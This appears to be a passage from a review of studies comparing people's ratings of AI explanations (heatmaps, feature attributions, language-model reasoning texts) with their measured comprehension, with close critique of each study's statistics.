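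In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in people without technical training. Participants read explanations of an AI system's individual predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. The explanations were feature attributions whose scores added up to the prediction. Participants rated their understanding highly at first, then lowered the rating after being tested on it.

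A reader can feel that they understand a model when they have understood only one of its decisions. In the earlier loan example, debt payments got by far the highest score, so a reader might conclude that the model relies mostly on debt. That is true for this applicant, but income could score higher than debt for someone with no debt and an irregular income.

Most rating studies ask people to judge an explanation right after reading it, before anything has exposed gaps in their understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo took their follow-up questions and writing exercise from research on this illusion of understanding, and both tasks lowered ratings of empty explanations.

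### Ease of reading

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues compared how easy people found an explanation with what they took from it. Their 200 participants, mostly without technical training, saw four accurate explanations of simple models that predicted disease risk. The first was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The second was a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied. The third was a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would have led to a more favorable prediction. The fourth was the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

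Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged from the explanation, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed how much body mass index and insulin mattered, but not whether raising them would raise the predicted risk. Similarly, in the loan case, a bar for "years at address" would not show whether staying longer helps an applicant.

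When statements could be judged from the explanation alone, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They also rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand than the other two, so ease ratings were a fair guide to how well people understood the information in the explanations.

On the other statements, people did badly with all four explanations, and the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one. Some of these errors may come from a test-taking habit, since people chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

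Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more open to misreading, but their data only partly support this. People over-read the map and the bar chart more than the counterfactual, but not significantly more than the model itself, which they had found hard to understand. Ease of reading may contribute to over-reading, but people also over-read explanations they find difficult.

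### Separating the useful part

Raters still have good reason to like clear writing. A reader who can't follow a sentence can't learn from it, so a rating should rise when a rewrite makes an explanation easier to follow. Ratings also reflect some real differences in content. For example, people found complete scientific explanations more satisfying than circular ones. Preferring jargon can be reasonable too. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers may treat an unfamiliar term as a sign that experts understand the matter, and may want to consult an expert before deciding.

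People's sensitivity to an explanation's tone can help or mislead them, depending on whether the tone reflects the model's confidence in its answer. Steyvers and colleagues instructed language models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and this strongly affected people's confidence. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording roughly matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations.

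A researcher can test how much of a higher rating reflects comprehension by changing one property of an explanation, keeping its information the same, and measuring both the rating and the score on a comprehension test. Suppose the bank rewrites its rule in legal language. The average rating falls from 5.5 to 4.9, and readers now predict 15 of 20 decisions correctly instead of 18. Raters who preferred the plain version were responding to something that helped them predict decisions. Now suppose the bank keeps the plain rule and adds a paragraph about its careful review process. The rating rises to 6.1, but readers still predict 18 decisions correctly, so the extra 0.6 points don't reflect better comprehension of the model.

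The studies of jargon and length each did part of this. Cruz and Lombrozo varied the wording but measured only ratings, while Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and checked people's judgements of the answers, but didn't ask them to rate the explanation. The placebic studies measured both ratings and performance, but they changed the information, so they cannot show how much style contributes. A full experiment would also need questions that the explanation does not answer, like those Xuan and colleagues used. Without them, a version that led people to read too much into the explanation could raise both the rating and the test score.

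## Ratings against test results: explanations of classifiers

Ratings influenced by length or jargon can still be a usable guide to comprehension if people mostly give high ratings to the explanations that help them. Checking this requires ratings and test results from the same people. Several teams have collected both for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

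Their results bear on two uses of ratings. A developer can use average ratings to choose between two explanations only if the higher-rated one also leads to higher test scores. Taking a particular reader's "I understand" at face value is justified only if, among people who saw the same explanation, those who rate it highly also do well on the test. Ratings can be reliable for one of these uses but not the other.

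### Film reviews and incomes

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared ratings with test results for explanations of two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME gave feature attributions. Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that made the same output very likely. The prototype method showed the stored example closest to the input. The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The composite method combined the other four.

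The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second dataset and method. After exclusions, the study had 39 user tests with 2,166 responses, about half from forward simulation and half from counterfactual simulation. Participants also answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers told them to give a high rating whenever the explanation showed the reasons for an output, even if the output was wrong. The table shows the average rating and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had explanations.

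| Method | Rating, film reviews | Accuracy change, film reviews | Rating, incomes | Accuracy change, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3* |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

*The only change in the table that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

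On the income data, LIME had both the highest rating and the only clear gain in accuracy, so a developer who went by ratings would have chosen well. The composite method had the second-highest rating there but barely changed accuracy. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead of by dataset, they found one more clear gain, of 9.5 points on counterfactual simulation with the prototype method. People had given that method the lowest rating on the income data. On forward simulation, people did slightly worse after seeing its explanations.

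These rankings are uncertain because the 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so each average comes from about four people. The researchers also made twenty comparisons, ten by dataset and ten by type of test. They found two significant results, but about one would be expected by chance even if no method worked.

Hase and Bansal then tested whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer correctly. On film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correctness. But the ranges also include a fairly useful relationship, since five points per step would add up to about 20 points between a rating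 of 2 and a rating of 6. Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out an association. Their analysis also used correctness after the explanation, not improvement, so it counted an answer as a success even if the person would have got it right without the explanation.

One example from the study suggests how someone can reasonably rate an explanation highly and still predict the model's output wrongly. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. A rater may reasonably find this clear. But participants then had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Without "bittersweet", the rule no longer applied, and the model switched to negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions on this item were right. The rating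 question was about the original sentence, while the test measured whether the explanation carried over to a new one.

### Fat on a plate

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also found that people's preference between two explanations could reverse when the task changed. The researchers showed people 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, an AI decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers had scripted the AI to be wrong about a quarter of the meals.

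The AI's explanations came in two forms. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and participants had to work out what the meals had in common. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the first form inductive, because people reason from examples to a conclusion, and the second deductive, because they reason from stated facts. Every participant who got explanations saw photographs for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

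In the simplified task, a forward simulation test, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with each form of explanation. However, 62% said they would rather use the AI whose explanations used photographs to assess meals, and 58% trusted it more.

In the decision task, a different group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred, overall, the AI that gave ingredient lists, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful.

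The lists they preferred did not lead to better decisions. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs but only 48% with lists. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could notice this by comparing the meal with the four photographs. Participants' ratings of how well they understood each recommendation did not differ between the two forms. A developer would therefore have judged the lists better based on preferences, the two forms equal based on perceived understanding, and the photographs better based on how people handled the AI's errors.

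Overall accuracy did not distinguish the forms either, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. A 15-point advantage on those plates adds less than 4 points overall, and the small disadvantage on the other plates cancels more than half of that gain.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. In the simplified task, people had to study the explanations to answer, and they preferred the form that took less work. They rated the lists as slightly more demanding, at 2.94 out of 5 against 2.79 for the other form. In the decision task, people could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many people did so with the lists, and that they may also have thought the AI that gave lists was more competent because it seemed to require more thought.

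A small follow-up partly supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simplified task. But they came from a different population, and many agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw photographs, the opposite of the main result. The effort account is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying effort on its own.

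The change of task may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the two tasks used different people and slightly different explanations. Each person saw about three wrong recommendations with each form, so the 15-point gap is imprecise, although the researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results. As in other error-finding tests, scores also depend on what people already know, in this case about food.

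Ratings did match performance when explanations were compared with no explanation. People who saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations, and they also trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and felt that they understood it better. The ratings led to the wrong choice only between two explanations that both helped. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmap studies, cites the reversal as a reason not to infer usefulness from ratings of trustworthiness or usability.

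### Three kinds of heatmap

More recent work has found a milder disagreement, in which a test showed a difference that the ratings did not. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of making heatmaps for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of the picture, guided backpropagation mostly picks out edges, and LIME divides the picture into sections and highlights some. The analysis covered 166 people, nearly all with degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw one kind of heatmap.

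For each of twelve categories of image, participants looked at three heatmaps, estimated what percentage of such images the classifier gets right, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six more. Estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation, and 21 with LIME. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps also made fewer wrong predictions than those who saw LIME heatmaps, 37% compared with about 40%. Average satisfaction was between 3.9 and 4.0 out of 5 for all three methods, and trust did not differ significantly either.

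These gains are small, and a questionnaire may be too coarse to detect them. Kares and colleagues also mention that in an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues, people ranked the heatmaps directly and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. They suggest that the results may differ because the questions were asked differently. If so, ranking would have identified the more useful heatmap where separate ratings showed a tie. But the earlier study had only 20 participants, and it found similar accuracy with both heatmaps.

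After two practice rounds, 96% of their participants agreed that they had developed a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the heatmaps. The participants then got well over a third of their predictions wrong, when flipping a coin would have got half wrong.

When people do badly with a heatmap but still rate it highly, they may have misread a correct heatmap or trusted an incorrect one. Kares and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they could not know how accurately each heatmap reflected the classifier.

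### Explanations of known correctness

The curve experiment by Baer and colleagues makes this possible because the researchers knew which peak or valley determined each curve's class. Of the 200 participants, 51 saw fully correct heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. The rest of the highlight fell on a neighbouring stretch of curve that was irrelevant to the class. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same, so their appearance did not reveal the error.

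All four groups did the same practice and test, then rated the explanations and described the rule in their own words.

| Correctness of heatmap | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule | Correlation between ratings and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 | .28 to .43 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 | mostly near 0 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 | mostly near 0 |
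| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 | mostly near 0 |

Comprehension fell as the correctness of the heatmaps dropped from 100% to 70%. It then stopped falling because it was already close to .500, the score expected from guessing. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of .10 or more between 70% and 55%. They could not determine whether the 85% correct heatmaps were worse than the fully correct ones, since the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about .15 to a slight gain.

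The averages don't show how the number of successful learners changed. With correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 80% right, but when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75%. Flawed heatmaps left almost nobody able to predict well, rather than making everyone a little worse.

Participants rated their own understanding lower when the heatmaps were less correct, but not nearly low enough. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood, compared with 40% and 37% in the two groups with the least correct heatmaps. A developer comparing these groups would have picked the correct heatmaps, so average ratings were of some use for choosing between explanations. But a developer with only a flawed heatmap would have found that nearly two in five people said they understood it, when hardly anyone could predict the AI better than by guessing. These people had also just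 completed twenty rounds with feedback, and as a group they were wrong about half the time.

Individual ratings were a weaker guide to test accuracy. Across all 200 people, none of the five ratings correlated with accuracy above .24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that ranking people by rating and by accuracy gives the same order. The ratings correlated much more strongly with one another, at .65 to .83. People who found the heatmap helpful also tended to find it satisfying and feel that they understood, so the five statements seem largely to have measured one overall impression.

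When Baer and colleagues analyzed each group separately, the ratings' correlations with accuracy were .28 to .43 for correct heatmaps and mostly near zero for the rest. The exceptions were helpfulness ratings, at .25 in the 85% group and .22 in the 55% group, which Baer and colleagues attributed to chance. Taken at face value, ratings carried some information about comprehension when the explanation was right and very little when it was flawed. This is a problem for anyone who uses ratings as a check, because a check is most needed when the explanation may be flawed, and a developer outside the laboratory usually cannot tell in advance whether it is.

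The researchers also split the group that saw correct heatmaps by whether people predicted the AI with at least 80% accuracy. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 people who did, and at −.15 to .10 among the 28 who did not. On this evidence, ratings were informative mainly among people who had already learned to predict the AI.

Only 12 of those 23 named the rule, that the AI looked for a local peak or valley. The other 11 could predict the AI but described something else or nothing definite. A rating of "I understand" from one of these 11 would be correct if understanding means being able to predict the AI, but not if it means being able to say what the AI looks for. The count of 12 depends partly on the judgement of two people, who scored all 200 descriptions separately, agreed on 173 and settled the rest by discussion.

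### What groups of fifty can show

The correlations were exploratory, since Baer and colleagues had not committed to these tests before seeing the data, and they are imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of .43 among 51 people is compatible with a true value from about .18 to .63, and one of .28 with a true value from about 0 to .52. A correlation of zero among 50 people is compatible with a true value as high as .28. The strongest correlation in the group with correct heatmaps is therefore probably above zero, but the weakest cannot be distinguished from those in the other groups.

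The division at 80% accuracy is even weaker evidence. With 23 people, a correlation of .33 could easily arise when the true value is zero. Splitting people by their test score also narrows the range of scores in each half, which tends to shrink any correlation. Baer and colleagues advise caution about this result for similar reasons.

A less obvious problem affects the groups at 70% and 55%. A rating can track differences in comprehension only if people differ in comprehension. If everybody guessed on all twenty test questions, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of

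√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ .11

The actual standard deviations in these groups were .131 and .125, so most of the differences between people were due to luck. Even a perfect measure of comprehension would have correlated only modestly with these scores. The near-zero correlations in these two groups are therefore poor evidence that ratings stop tracking comprehension when explanations are badly flawed.

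The 85% group is a better test because its scores varied well beyond what guessing would produce (standard deviation .179), and some of its members predicted the AI accurately. Ratings could therefore have correlated with scores, but most of the correlations were near zero. The evidence that ratings lose their value when an explanation is flawed comes mainly from these 51 people, whose heatmaps were only slightly wrong.

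The finding about perceived understanding depends only on the share of people who said they understood and the same group's test results, not on correlations. The mismatch at 70% and 55% is too large for sampling error to explain. The size of the drop in perceived understanding is less certain. With the two lowest groups combined, the drop from 59% is about 20 points, with a margin of roughly 17 points either way.

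The setting limits both findings. There was no real AI, the rule was simple, and every explanation was a heatmap over an unfamiliar curve. Baer and colleagues chose this setting so that prior knowledge could not help. With photographs or loan applications, people might notice that a highlight is in the wrong place and lower their rating, which would make ratings more useful. They might also rate a wrong explanation highly because it matches what they expected.

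A larger study could settle whether the correctness of explanations changes how closely ratings track understanding. It would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of .35 in one group from a correlation of zero in the other. It would also need a task on which some people still learn the rule from flawed explanations, since otherwise there would again be no differences in learning for the ratings to track.

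## Ratings against test results: written reasoning from language models

Nobody in the curve experiment could tell by looking whether a heatmap was correct. Written reasoning gives readers more to check. They can redo the arithmetic, compare the facts with what they know and notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, so their ratings might be better informed. But they are judging an argument, and the model may not rely on it when it answers the next question.

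### Good arguments, wrong predictions

In 2023, Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and its answers show how this can happen. GPT-4 answered yes and gave the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Anyone who accepts this sensible explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it wasn't.

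To find out how common such cases were, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions. Each model explained its answers in two ways, by reasoning before the answer and by justifying it afterwards. People rated each explanation's plausibility, based on its facts and logic. The researchers compared these ratings with simulation precision, the share of readers' predictions that were right.

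Among the four explanations of each question, plausibility and precision were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.01. A developer who always picked the most plausible explanation would have got about the same precision by picking at random.

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

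Chen, Zhong and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain their result, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. But that correlation measures noise only in the ratings, and the precision scores were probably noisy too. Readers could infer an answer to about 59% of the ten related questions per explanation, so a typical precision score was based on about six questions. If readers are right 80% of the time, chance alone gives a six-question score a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

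If only 30% of the variation in precision was real, a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as 0.5 × √(0.39 × 0.3), or about 0.17. The observed figure is far below that, so noise is probably not masking a strong relationship, although it could be masking a weak one.

The experiment also compared reasoning traces, which a model writes before it answers, with justifications written afterwards. GPT-4's traces were less precise than its justifications (81.1% against 83.9%), and GPT-3.5's were slightly more precise (77.3% against 76.8%). Traces should have had the advantage, because only they can influence the answer.

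Both models are now old, the raters judged facts and logic rather than their own understanding, and precision has no baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) fixes the last two problems, though it again uses GPT-4. Its 28 volunteers, all university students, saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They saw GPT-4's explanation only in the second phase. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out what the model would say.

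With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct predictions. If the predictions are treated as independent, the gain in accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so there may have been no gain at all. The abstract is more positive, and its claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy includes people.

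The small gain depended on the kind of follow-up question. The researchers used seven kinds, which fall into three groups.

| Follow-up questions | Predictions per phase | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 300 | 53% | 53% |
| Original question with a small edit | 300 | 78% | 82% |
| Original question with a condition changed to reverse the answer | 100 | 36% | 40% |

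The small edits replaced a word with a similar one, changed "all" to something like "some", or added a fact. Many volunteers did well on these even without explanations, by assuming the model would repeat its first answer. In the last group, a question about whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan was changed to ask about a world where the sea is 4,000 metres higher. Volunteers did worse than guessing on such questions, with or without explanations. One wrote that the explanation assumed "all conditions align", but the follow-up had changed the conditions.

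Some explanations made people's predictions worse. One volunteer read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

On questions written by language models, these volunteers were right far less often than the readers in the 2023 study, who were right about 80% of the time. One reason is that the earlier readers could skip questions that the explanation didn't settle, while the volunteers had to answer them all. But if the earlier readers had guessed on those questions, their accuracy would still have been nearly 70%. They had also passed an 11-question entrance test, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

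The explanations always came in the second phase, so part of the rise in confidence may come from practice. But practice should also improve accuracy, so it doesn't explain why confidence rose so much more than accuracy. For these volunteers, greater confidence in predicting the model was poor evidence of greater ability to predict it.

### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

A developer who shows users a model's reasoning must choose a format for it. For a loan application, plain step-by-step reasoning might read, "Income is 3,000. Debt payments are 1,380. That is 46%, so refuse." In Plan-and-Solve, the model first writes a plan ("Find the income, find the debt payments, compare the ratio with the limit") and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, the model splits the problem into smaller questions, such as what share of income goes on debt, and answers them in order.

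Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared these three formats with three others: a direct answer with no request for reasoning; self-consistency, which samples five lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer; and Buffer of Thoughts, which retrieves a general template for the type of problem and fills it in. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six formats. The problems covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining sources.

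The researchers recruited students through announcements in class, and 50 completed the study in time. Each student worked on three problems and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. For one problem, the researchers planted a single error in some of the texts, and participants had to pick the wrong step or choose "No error" or "I cannot determine". For another, all the texts were correct, and participants rated how easy the reasoning was to understand and how much they would rely on it. At the end, participants chose the format they found "most helpful for evaluating AI-generated outputs".

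| Format | Votes for most helpful | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Reliance (1–5) | False alarms on correct texts | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3.66 | 3.32 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 4.12 | 4.04 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 3.61 | 3.37 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
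| Least-to-Most | 11 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 3.08 | 3.54 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Five people saw no difference between the formats. Among the rest, Plan-and-Solve got the most votes, with 26% of the total compared with 22% for plain reasoning. But people raised more than twice as many false alarms with Plan-and-Solve as with plain reasoning, and located far fewer of the errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but that plain reasoning is better for checking.

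The counts make the first half of this conclusion doubtful. Plan-and-Solve beat plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11, so the two would have tied if one voter had switched. Least-to-Most also got 11 votes. The three structured formats got 31 votes in total, an average of about 10 each, which is slightly fewer than plain reasoning got.

The difference in false alarms, five versus two, is also too small to rely on. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

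The difference in locating errors is better supported. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a probability of about 1 in 250 that two equally good formats would produce a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21. But this is one of the widest gaps among the 15 possible pairs of the six formats, so the evidence is weaker than if these two had been the only formats compared.

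The percentages also leave out people who saw no error or couldn't decide where it was. Counting them, participants located 21 of 24 errors with plain reasoning and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve, which is still a large difference. The formats differed little in how often participants noticed that something was wrong. They did so in more than 90% of flawed texts in every format, and plain reasoning had the lowest rate, at 22 of 24 against 23 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve.

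The researchers also planted errors in only six texts for each of these two formats, a limitation that a larger sample of people would not fix. If two or three of the errors in Plan-and-Solve happened to be hard to locate, the format would look worse than it is. One odd result gives some reason to suspect this. Participants who had located an error also said what kind it was, and with Plan-and-Solve none of the 12 got this right, compared with 10 of 21 with plain reasoning.

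### Which question the raters answered

Other answers from the same participants matched their performance. They rated plain reasoning highest for ease of understanding and for reliance, and with it they located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms. A developer who chose a format by either average rating would have picked the one with the best results. The ratings were less reliable for the other formats. Least-to-Most came second for locating errors but second to last for ease of understanding.

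Participants also voted on eight narrower questions, and some of those votes fit the test results better than the overall vote did. Sixteen people said plain reasoning made incorrect steps easiest to detect, and 6 said Plan-and-Solve did. Thirteen said Least-to-Most made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, while 10 chose plain reasoning and 5 chose Plan-and-Solve. In the test, people also located the most errors with Least-to-Most and plain reasoning. Plain reasoning got the most votes across the eight questions, with 91 to Plan-and-Solve's 87.

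Plan-and-Solve did best on confidence. Sixteen people said it made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while 4 said this of plain reasoning. It also won by 15 votes to 6 on showing how the steps relate to each other. A visible plan may make reasoning look well organised without making a wrong figure easier to spot.

These results suggest that a question about a specific task is a better guide than a general question about helpfulness. The survey in the Social Security experiment also suggested this. But people in both studies answered after attempting the task, so they could draw on their memory of how it had gone, which raters who have only read an explanation cannot do.

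The data give little support to Lim and colleagues' warning that people also trusted the preferred formats without wanting to check them. On a scale where 1 meant "I would definitely verify it" and 5 meant "I would not verify it", Plan-and-Solve averaged 2.64 and plain reasoning 2.44, both between "probably verify" and "not sure". All the texts that people rated for reliance were correct, so relying on them was reasonable. The researchers would have needed ratings of flawed texts too to show misplaced trust.

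The study also doesn't show whether the people who voted for Plan-and-Solve were the ones who did badly with it. It compares averages for formats, and each person rated some problems and looked for errors in others. Seeing the same problem six times probably made errors easier to notice in every format, because a wrong figure stands out to someone who has just read the right one. Outside the study, people usually see only one version.

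### Which sentence the model used

Participants also had to choose the step that led most directly to the final answer. Lim and colleagues had no answer key for this question, so they measured only how much participants agreed with each other. Agreement was low for every format, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. It was lowest for Buffer of Thoughts, although that format had the largest share of participants (64%) who identified a step where the approach changed.

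Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found a way to make an answer key. (Goldberg also co-wrote the argument that people cannot judge faithfulness.) They took the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school maths problems. They then deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. Their rule was:

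an earlier sentence influences a later one if deleting it makes the model write a later sentence with a different meaning

The models ran without randomness, so only the deletion could have caused a change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the scores in between.

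Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they read a language model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and tried to pick the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, that had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the later sentence would have begun if the influential one had been missing. They took 52 seconds per question on average, and the best performers earned a bonus.

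Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reached 48%. A scientific or technical background, frequent use of AI, and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

Combining people's answers gave slightly better results than a typical individual achieved. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of the 25, or 40% (the abstract gives 42%). The improvement is uncertain, because someone guessing would get about six of the 25 right on average, and would get ten or more right about 7% of the time.

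The average of 29% combines very different results for the two models. People chose correctly 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% with Qwen-3, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The below-chance score suggests that people were following a consistent rule that led them to wrong answers, perhaps looking for the sentence with the most relevant content.

One question shows how a sensible reader could be wrong. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and another reads "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick the restatement, but the second option is correct. Without it, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint.

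This example also shows a weakness in the answer key. The figure of 60 metres appears in the problem itself, so the model can still find it after the restatement is deleted. The deletion then changes nothing, and the test counts the restatement as having no influence, even if the model uses it when both are present. Similarly, if a bank's model writes "Debt payments are 1,380" and the application contains the same figure, deleting the sentence may not affect the percentage that follows. The test is best at detecting sentences that nothing else in the text can replace, but many readers would understand "the step the model relied on" more broadly.

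The question about sprints is also about how the model phrases its next sentence, not what determines its answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and a reader could have followed every calculation and still failed this test. Levy and colleagues treat recognising these influences as necessary for understanding how a model uses its reasoning, but someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right doesn't need to recognise them.

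Participants in the study rated from 1 to 5 how well they expected to do, and these ratings had almost no correlation with their scores (−0.09). As with the badly flawed heatmaps, though, luck explained much of the difference between people's scores. If everyone had guessed on 50 questions with four options, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 6 percentage points. It was actually 8.6, so luck could account for about half of the variance. The result therefore shows that people couldn't predict how they would do on a task that almost everyone did badly, but not whether self-assessments would be informative on a task that some people can do.

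### Learning from an explanation

In all of these tests, people could see the explanation while they answered. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) took it away before the test in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, as in the chess study. They reported that the explanations, which language models wrote, got high ratings but did not help people learn.

Participants had to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the suspects most evenly. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would give:

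information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, while a test that singles out one yields 0.54 bits. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

A program worked out this strategy from examples and expressed it as formal rules. Language models translated the rules into plain English, and other language models combined the translations into explanations. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 62 practised with the models' explanations, 42 practised with short explanations written by experts, and 40 practised without any. All three groups saw whether their practice answers were right. They then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number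 in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanations. A comparison between groups of 40 and 62 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The high ratings came from three language models (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini), not from people. Two of them had also written explanations for the study. The participants were not asked which explanations they preferred, so the experiment can't show that human ratings are misleading.

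Even as evidence about automated ratings, this result is weaker than it first appears, because the ratings and the experiment made different comparisons. The language models scored these explanations higher than two alternatives: text from a language model that had worked directly from the rules, without the translations, and fixed templates from earlier studies of a game and a sorting method. Participants saw neither alternative. The experiment compared the new explanations with the experts' short ones and with practice alone, and the reported ratings don't rank those three. A fair test would have the same raters score both sets of explanations that people learned from, then check whether the higher-rated set led to better learning.

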